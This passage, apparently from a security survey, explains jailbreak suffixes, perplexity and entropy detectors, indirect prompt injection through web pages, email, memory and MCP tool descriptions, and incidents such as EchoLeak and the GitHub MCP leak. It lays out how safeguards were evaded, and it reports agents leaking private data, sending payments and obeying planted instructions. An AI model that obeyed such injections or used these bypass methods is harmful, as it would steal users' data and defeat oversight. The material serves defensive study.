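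The guarantee does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even without a suffix, suffixes longer than *d*, or requests that the attacker has reworded. If the attacker puts a request for a weapon recipe inside a bedtime story, for example, erasing the last 20 tokens won't recover the plain request. The guarantee also sets no limit on false alarms. Each shortened version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm, so Kumar and colleagues measured these separately. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

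An attacker can also put adversarial tokens somewhere other than the end of a prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that the position of GCG tokens substantially affects how often they succeed, so tests that use only suffixes can misjudge how vulnerable a model is. Erase-and-check can cover other positions, but it needs many more checks. For a 60-token prompt, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end adds 20 checks. If the attacker's block could be anywhere, the number rises to about 1,000. If the attacker could scatter six tokens through the prompt, there are about 50 million ways to choose which six to erase. On the short prompts in the erase-and-check study, covering six scattered tokens took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single block of up to 20 tokens.

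Kumar and colleagues also used GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter itself. Adding twelve tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. The trained detectors that many products now use may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A faster version of erase-and-check, which tries only a random 30% of the shortened prompts, restored detection to more than 90% but without the guarantee.

### When the attack reads like ordinary text

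Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not what they ask for. If the 20 suffix tokens in the earlier example had an average log-probability of −3 instead of −9, the prompt's perplexity would be about 20 with or without them. A window over the suffix alone would also score about 20, so no threshold could separate the prompt with the suffix from the prompt without it.

Newer searches produce such text by rewarding readability as well as compliance. Some build the suffix from left to right, choosing words that are likely in context, and others train a language model to write it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its fluent suffixes, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 stopped GCG's suffixes but missed the fluent ones. The fluent suffixes had no such advantage over GCG's against a filter that judged the meaning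 of the model's output.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of readable jailbreak attempts. The perplexity signal did not fire at any of five thresholds, though 346 of the attempts succeeded. The audit treats this as a deployment mistake, since the filter's inventors had warned that it wouldn't catch attacks written by people.

In some settings, attacks have lower perplexity than harmless text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of malicious documents planted in collections that a model searches for answers. It reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC was 0.548 on one collection of general questions and 0.760 on another. On financial texts it was 0.197, because the genuine documents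 were harder to predict (mean perplexity 20.1) than the malicious ones (11.4). A filter that blocked high-perplexity financial texts would have tended to remove genuine documents and keep the attacks.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) recovers part of the signal with a different statistic, entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it. A search for fluent text has more options where many next words are plausible, so a fluent suffix can produce a run of high-entropy positions even when each word is unremarkable.

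Their detector takes the typical entropy of the system prompt as a baseline. For each token in the user's message, it calculates how far the entropy is above or below that baseline and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. In normal text, the positive and negative differences roughly cancel. An excess of 0.5 units at each of 20 tokens would be easy to miss at any single token, but it adds 10 to the total. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, and it estimates that the suffix begins where the total last rose from zero.

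Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attacks from five search methods, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. On Llama-2-7B, plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.46, and the entropy detector had an AUC of 0.88. The entropy detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter.

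If the detector missed attacks and flagged harmless prompts at equal rates on this balanced set, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both rates were 18%. The researchers suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a simulation with mostly harmless traffic, this cut the classifier's runs by 17–22% without making detection worse. The study's six models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, and the attacks weren't optimised to keep entropy low.

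### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat GCG as the standard example of an attack on individual tokens, as *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. But the original algorithm has struggled with larger and newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were really harmful, and found that GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% of those to a Llama model with one billion and 4.0% of those to gpt-oss-20b. On requests for harmful code, the rate for gpt-oss-20b was 12.3%.

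The models differ in more than size. Tan and colleagues also ran a fairly short search to save computing time, so a determined attacker might exceed the 4.0% success rate. Their results also cast doubt on older figures. A common way to score GCG counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, the attack worked on 93.3% of requests to the Qwen model, about 31 points higher than the rate when GPT-4o judged the answers.

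AI agents have since improved the search. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them repeatedly write and test new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen, their best algorithm made the classifier label 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Most of the gains came from recombining known techniques and adjusting their settings.

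The agents also developed algorithms by making small, unrelated models output random strings of tokens. Researchers then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method. Each test only required making the model print one fixed word, which is far easier than getting an agent to finish a harmful task. Only the search algorithm carried over to the larger model, and each attack still needed access to that model's weights.

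Gradient attacks require the model's weights, which limits who can use them. An attacker without the weights has to hope that a suffix optimised on another model will transfer, and it often doesn't. An attacker who runs an open model privately doesn't need a suffix, as Jain and colleagues noted, because further training can remove the model's safety training. The method is most useful against an open model that someone else operates, such as a company's safety classifier, because the attacker can download an identical copy and optimise against it.

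Many attackers don't need optimized suffixes. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a catalogue of jailbreaks from deployed systems in which ordinary users, without access to gradients, relied on role-play and similar techniques. A perplexity filter alone therefore protects a company against GCG's gibberish but not against the jailbreaks its users are more likely to try.

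Developers can use the stronger searches to test their defences. *Claudini* argues that a defence should at least withstand attack algorithms that AI agents devise specifically against it. Few published defences have been tested this way, and adaptive attacks have already defeated most of the twelve defences in one prominent study.

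## Indirect prompt injection through content the model reads

Indirect prompt injections arrive in the content a model reads, unlike jailbreaks, which arrive in the user's own message. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and described the attack. An attacker writes instructions into a source, such as a web page, which the application later retrieves to answer a user's ordinary question. The model reads the instructions along with the user's request and follows them. The user then gets an answer that looks normal, or the application acts in the background without the user noticing.

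The researchers built a chat app on GPT-4 with mock search, email and memory tools. In one test, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the search returned a page with a short comment, invisible to human readers, that instructed the model to run another search. The second search returned a longer set of instructions, so the attacker had to hide only a few words on the first page.

They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They gave it a hidden instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about their plans for the next day, their work, and then whether they wrote under their own name. It later offered a link that could have passed the name to the attacker.

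At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it obeyed similar text on a web page.

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but Greshake and colleagues didn't measure how often it succeeded. They used mock applications and pages stored on their own computers to avoid planting instructions where real users might retrieve them. Their prompts often worked on the first attempt, though injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were much less effective inside larger programs.

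### Where attackers put instructions

Anyone can publish a web page and try to raise its search ranking. Attackers can also post on other people's sites, for example in a comment or a job listing. Email is more direct because the attacker can send instructions to an inbox that an assistant reads. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of this at the security company Forcepoint, using a summariser that had no protection.

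Documents can contain instructions too. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions job applicants who hid recommendations in their résumés and academics who hid requests for positive reviews in their papers. Calendar invitations, code comments and the descriptions of third-party tools can also contain such instructions.

Microsoft describes an attack that puts instructions in a link rather than in the page it opens. The instructions go in the fragment, the part of a web address after a # sign, which the browser doesn't send to the website's server. In Microsoft's scenario, a finance analyst clicks an emailed link to a real news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. The tool copies the full address into its prompt, including the fragment, which contains an instruction to make the summary very negative.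 A detector that scanned only the article would miss this instruction.

Some models can also read instructions in images. Greshake and colleagues had some success with this on LLaVA, a small open model. Unit 42 found a web page that displayed its instructions as an image, which some AI tools could convert back into text. A text-only detector would miss instructions in images unless the application converted them to text first.

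Users can also deliver the attack themselves. A website can add instructions to text that a user copies. When the user pastes that text into a chatbot, the application labels it as the user's own words.

### How text can be invisible to people but not to models

A web page's file contains text and rules for displaying it. A browser applies the rules, so the reader doesn't see text that the rules hide, shrink to a single pixel or colour to match the background. Many AI applications instead extract the words and discard the rules, which removes the evidence that some of the words were hidden.

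Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI assistants, five of them hidden. One of the six was to say that a subscription was free, although the page gave its price as £52. Four of the instructions reached the model as ordinary text. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and in an image's alternative text. Other applications keep such material, so a page that is harmless to one assistant can be dangerous to another. Bing Chat, for example, read instructions in comments when Greshake and colleagues tested it.

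Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how the format in which a model receives a web page affects whether it obeys injections in that page. They took 100 injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved clues about what was visible. Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying in 8% of plain-text runs. Full HTML also reduced the rate to 1.1%, but this is weaker evidence of resistance because a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly from pages that were too long for the model.

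An application could compare the extracted text with what a browser would display and flag the difference, but this would also flag text that developers hide for good reasons, such as button labels for screen readers, and would miss instructions that attackers leave visible. Plainly visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87% of injections were invisible. About half of their cases were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. This may explain much of the gap.

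### How memory makes an injection last

An injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a fresh context. But many assistants now have a memory that stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. An attacker who gets a sentence into this memory no longer needs the user to return to the page that contained the injection.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested an injection that made their chat app save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the app behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the saved instructions again, which in this harmless test made it talk like a pirate.

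*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into three steps: the assistant must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. Suppose a document gets an assistant to remember that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. When the user asks for an export weeks later, the malicious document is no longer there for a detector to scan, and the memory looks like a preference the user once expressed.

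The researchers planted such instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, and Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. The overall success rate is lower because the assistant must store the memory, retrieve it and act on it. In one set-up, where separate software managed the memory, the overall rate reached 66% on agent tasks related to the false memory.

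Separate memory software may decide what to store after a conversation ends, so a check on the live conversation won't cover that decision. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark, tests for delayed effects by adding an injection to a tool output and then running further tasks in order. It leaves the user's requests and later tool outputs unchanged, so the injection can affect later sessions only through memory.

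A detector can also check memories before the assistant saves them. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which a travel assistant read hidden text on a web page, stored a fake booking provider as trustworthy and later recommended it. Forcepoint proposes scoring each new memory for risk, then rejecting the most suspicious ones or asking the user to confirm them.

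### Pranks and self-defence on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each. Software first looked for common phrases, such as instructions to disregard earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then assessed the text's intent and whether it seemed out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem when they searched part of the archive, and reviewers confirmed only 12,075 of their 27,860 matches.

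Few of the injections Google found attempted data theft or destruction, and those that did mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Some of the others were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and some asked it to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading.

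Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so we can't tell how many cases there were.

Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's archive, and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The sites' own operators added 81% of the injections. The table covers a larger set of 15,387 injections, which includes results from two other search services. Some injections had more than one aim.

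| Apparent aim | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Asking for random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbidding use of the page for training |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Asking any AI to include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replacing the task with another |
| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | Asking for only positive reviews |
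| Steal data | 13 | Asking for the system prompt |

An injected instruction with a harmless aim can still make a user's assistant return nonsense instead of a summary. It may therefore be right for a detector to remove these instructions, but counting every one as an attempted crime would greatly exaggerate the threat.

### Theft and fraud

Security companies have found more serious cases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that Forcepoint found on live websites. They included separate instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete files, and hand over a secret key. Less serious ones included a request for a poem about corn and an attempt to fill summaries with the word "cows".

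Sewani argues that similar text recurring across sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, but many of those cases were defensive or merely disruptive, so site owners may be copying one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

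Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 injections meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, tested how 26 models responded to a malicious site. The site posed as documentation for a software library and contained hidden text telling agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. Zscaler ran each model in an agent it had built that could browse the web and make payments. Four models made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models.

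The test used no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. But a limit might not have helped. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay within agents' usual limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site identified it as the real one. Two of the 26 models treated it as real in at least one test, but none did when the agent also had the official site for comparison.

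Criminals seem increasingly interested in indirect prompt injection. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

### What the scans cannot count

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. It also leaves out emails and private documents, where attackers can place injections and an assistant may have access to much more sensitive data. A malicious site can serve its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page. Searches for known phrases also miss unfamiliar wording and many injections in languages other than English.

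Adding up the companies' findings would count some sites twice. The site asking for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's reports, and a fake running blog appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's.

The scans also can't show how many agents read or obeyed these pages. Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation site and found that it had received payments, but all were larger than the sum the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams.

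## How agents are hijacked through third-party tools

A planted instruction can make an assistant write a misleading summary. If the assistant also has tools, the instruction can make it use them with the user's permissions. For example, a stranger who can't open the user's mailbox can still send it an email containing instructions, and an agent that reads the email can be made to open all the others.

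Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when an attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks. Willison considers language models extremely vulnerable to this because they act on any text that sounds convincing. Ordinary access controls don't help much, since a mail server, for example, receives a valid request from the user's own agent.

An attacker can sometimes make an agent misuse its access without injecting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The user can start any of nine built-in tasks with a click, but the assistant didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The tasks were built into the product, so a detector would have had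 no malicious instruction to find.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted. According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, Anthropic gave the standard to a fund within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP software kits a month, four times the figure at the start of the year.

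To offer tools to agents, a company or hobbyist writes an MCP server, a program that runs on either the user's computer or the publisher's. When an application connects, the server sends each tool's name and a plain-language description. The application puts these descriptions into the model's context, and the model uses them to choose a tool. The server then runs the tool and returns the output.

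The publisher of an MCP server supplies text that the model reads before and after it uses a tool, and can change that text later. MCP servers often hold the user's passwords or access keys. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation whose MCP servers connected to the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in one week.

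### Descriptions, outputs and later changes

In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. Invariant built a tool described as adding two numbers. The full description also included instructions for the agent to read the user's private login key and include it in the call. When Invariant connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, the agent sent the key to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the part containing the key.

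A poisoned tool description enters the context before the user asks for anything, so a detector that scans only user prompts and tool outputs will miss it. Microsoft (2026) published guidance in June for companies on detecting and containing attacks through MCP tools. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) notes that a hijacked agent can leak data through tool calls the company has already approved.

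Tool outputs can contain an attack even if the tool's publisher is honest, because many tools return text that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages and comments on code. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on which output contains the injection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, worked through 20 office tasks that each needed three tools. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the injection was in the first output, 4 when it was in the second and 2 when it was in the third.

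Most of that fall occurred because the agent finished the task before it reached the injected output. In the runs that did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first output, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to show whether the model resisted later injections better. A detector that scanned only the first output to save time would have missed a third of the successful attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model, never carried out the attacker's action, partly because it was less likely to call tools at all.

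After the user approves a tool's harmless description, the publisher can also have the server send a different one, which Invariant calls a rug pull. Invariant recommends pinning, in which the application stores a fingerprint of the approved version and refuses to run any version that doesn't match.

Even when an MCP server is pinned to a single release, the packages it relies on can change. Help Net Security reports that one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks because its launcher downloaded the latest versions. In all, 23 of 69 packages changed. The security company Corelight, which found the problem, then froze every package for five servers and saw no changes over two weeks and 457 launches. But frozen packages also don't get security updates, so someone has to keep reviewing them.

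These were ordinary updates to packages that nobody had tampered with. Users also can't stop updates to a server that runs on the publisher's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study in which Ox Security, another security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where outsiders couldn't verify the code.

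Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran suspicious code during installation or loading. Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Rug pulls may therefore be less common than tools that are malicious from the start, though Ox may not have seen every server's first release. A tool that was malicious from the start has no clean earlier version to compare it with.

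### How one tool can change the use of another

The descriptions of all connected tools share one context, so text from one tool can affect how the agent uses another. Invariant tested this by connecting Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a false rule about where emails had to go. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

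Invariant calls this shadowing. The agent never ran the malicious tool, so a log of its actions would show only the trusted email tool, and checking which tools it used would not reveal the attack. Comparing the recipient with the user's request could catch the change.

Malicious instructions can also pass from one agent to another. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes tests by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, on agents at organisations including Google, JP Morgan Chase and the French government. Mohiuddin gave the instructions to a minor agent, such as one that translates text, and that agent passed them on. The next agent followed them because it accepted instructions from other agents inside the organisation by default. A detector placed only where text enters the organisation can't check what the agents send one another.

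### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* and *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his short commentaries on the two incidents described below.

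A stranger can't instruct an agent that reads private files but no outside content. If the agent also reads outside content and can't send anything out, an injection may still corrupt its answer, but the attacker doesn't receive the files.

Users usually approve tools one at a time, so they may not notice when the combination lets an agent read private data, take in content from strangers and send information out. For example, a tool that reads company documents and another that opens web pages each seem reasonable alone. But the agent can send private data out by including it in the address of a web page it requests. An ordinary email account provides all three abilities, since it holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies.

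*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which users could connect to Gmail and the web. The attack used instructions hidden in an email to make the agent find sensitive messages and open a web address containing their contents. The request came from Deep Research's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was no public evidence of victims.

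The combination matters for data theft, but an agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage on a stranger's instructions even if it has no private data to leak.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions by searching an employee's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported a way to steal data from it by sending one email. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

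*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' own account of the attack. The attacker needed no access to the company and could email an employee from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and placed them in the same context. Instructions in the email told the model to put the most sensitive information from that context in the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email.

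Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious emails from the model | The email resembled ordinary business instructions |
| Link removal | Delete outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| Browser restrictions | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service could fetch data from other sites |
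| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

Ravia argues that such an email is inherently hard to classify, because its instructions could be meant for the employee. In the Phi-3 experiment, the colleague's request for a reply was hard to classify for the same reason, though that email was harmless. Good training data for the classifier was also scarce.

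Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. But the only known thefts took place in researchers' own tests, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers.

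Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

Removing the links blocks one way for data to leak, but the confused deputy problem remains because a stranger's email can still share a context with internal files. The option to exclude outside messages addresses that problem more directly, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone who wants help with emails from customers.

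Ravia proposes a narrower rule that text from outside the organisation shouldn't be able to direct the model to data from inside it. He calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation". Aim Labs developed a commercial guardrail based on the idea, so it had an interest in arguing that existing safeguards were inadequate. The failure of Microsoft's safeguards supports that argument, but Ravia gives no detection rate for Aim Labs' guardrail.

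### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read these issues and work in any private repository its user can open.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account that had a public repository for a simple game and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue containing malicious instructions on the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. The model read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. The leaked details included the fictional user's salary and plans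 to move to South America.

By default, the desktop app asks the user to approve each tool call, so a careful user might have stopped the attack. But Invariant notes that many people choose to always allow a tool and stop checking what it does. Invariant also says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack, but it doesn't name the detectors or give figures.

GitHub's server had worked as intended. It returned an issue the user had asked to see, opened repositories the user owned and published a pull request from the user's account. The danger came from how the agent used these functions in sequence, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by correcting its server.

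Invariant recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and monitoring their tool calls. It also published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, so an agent that had read an issue in the public repository couldn't then open a private one. The rule doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, but it would also block a legitimate request to copy a correction from one repository to another.

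Microsoft could remove the links that EchoLeak exploited without taking away anything its customers needed. But publishing pull requests is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to GitHub. When attackers can leak data through a function that users want, the defender has to decide which uses of it to allow.

### What MCPTox measured

Invariant's demonstrations showed that poisoned tool descriptions could work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,348 attacks using 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. Each test paired an ordinary user request with a malicious tool whose description contained a false rule. This tool appeared in the agent's context alongside the server's real ones.

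The attack counted as a success only if the agent used a real tool to carry out the attacker's action. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from the calculation so that a model wouldn't appear safer just because it often failed to produce a usable answer.

| Type of attack | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the function that the malicious tool claims to offer | A request for the time makes the agent read a private key | 36.7% |
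| The malicious tool claims to be a background check | A request to create a file makes the agent read a private key first | 26.7% |
| The malicious tool changes a detail of another tool's call | The agent sends an email to the wrong person | 46.7% |

Changing a detail worked best, possibly because the agent still called the tool that the user's request required. Invariant demonstrated this kind of attack with the email tool. It is hard to spot from the sequence of tools alone, because the sequence is correct.

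Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. It was lowest for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off, at 5.1%. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for the smaller Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%.

Wang and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter version when both used reasoning, and attacks succeeded much less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) than against the small GPT-4o-mini (61.8%). Attacks may also have failed on some weak models because those models couldn't follow the false rule.

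Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the agent had usually ignored the malicious description. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the malicious tool itself. The benchmark doesn't count these calls as successful attacks, though the description had influenced the agent and the call could be dangerous if the tool contained harmful code.

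In one experiment, Wang and colleagues moved attacks from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of injections in tool outputs, into tool descriptions. The attacks' success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% with reasoning and zero without it. A tool output is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many and has to state when its instruction applies. Attacks in the two places can therefore look different, and a detector trained only on malicious outputs may miss malicious descriptions.

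In the other experiment, the researchers added well-known hijacking phrases to the descriptions. Average success rose by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, so a detector that relies on such phrases could miss attacks that work almost as well without them. One addition lowered the success rate for changed details on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because the model had learned to resist that style.

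All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't show the rates for current agents. People designed the attack templates and language models filled them in. Nobody adapted the attacks to a particular defence, so a determined attacker might have done better against the same models.

### When the provider writes the instructions

In December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro reported a prompt injection through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which controls the company's cloud services through typed commands. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), his agent had been using the tool normally for about an hour when some requests returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent, in place of the usual data.

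The text included a request for the user's login name, email address and public internet address, and for the agent's model, task, operating instructions and list of tools. None of this was needed to answer the developer's questions about servers and bills. He didn't send the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

The developer checked whether someone had intercepted the connection. The responses had a valid Alibaba certificate, and he found nothing on his computer that could have altered them. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that a different program received the same text when it identified itself exactly as the official tool, but received normal responses when he changed the version number in that identification. He ran these tests on one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud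 then confirmed that it had sent the text.

The company called it a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered when an agent sent requests at a high rate. It said it would use the information only for security and would stop sending such measures as prompts. This doesn't fully explain the incident, because the developer also received the text after a single request. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier heavy use may have flagged his account or set-up.

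The text entered through the same route as any malicious tool output, although the tool wasn't an MCP server. The service's own operator wrote the instructions, whereas in EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration an outsider put them into content that an honest service delivered. Checking the publisher's identity, verifying the certificate and pinning the software would not have stopped the text, because the publisher was genuine and the instructions came from its servers. A company that reduces false alarms by exempting well-known providers from scanning would also have let it through.

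## Prompt shields and other input classifiers

An input classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects. It only estimates how likely a text is to be an attack, and doesn't carry out instructions in the text.

Suppose the email assistant opens a 1,200-token newsletter from a supplier. About two-thirds of the way down, the newsletter contains a one-sentence instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to ignore the user's request and forward the latest invoices to an outside address.

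### From text to decision

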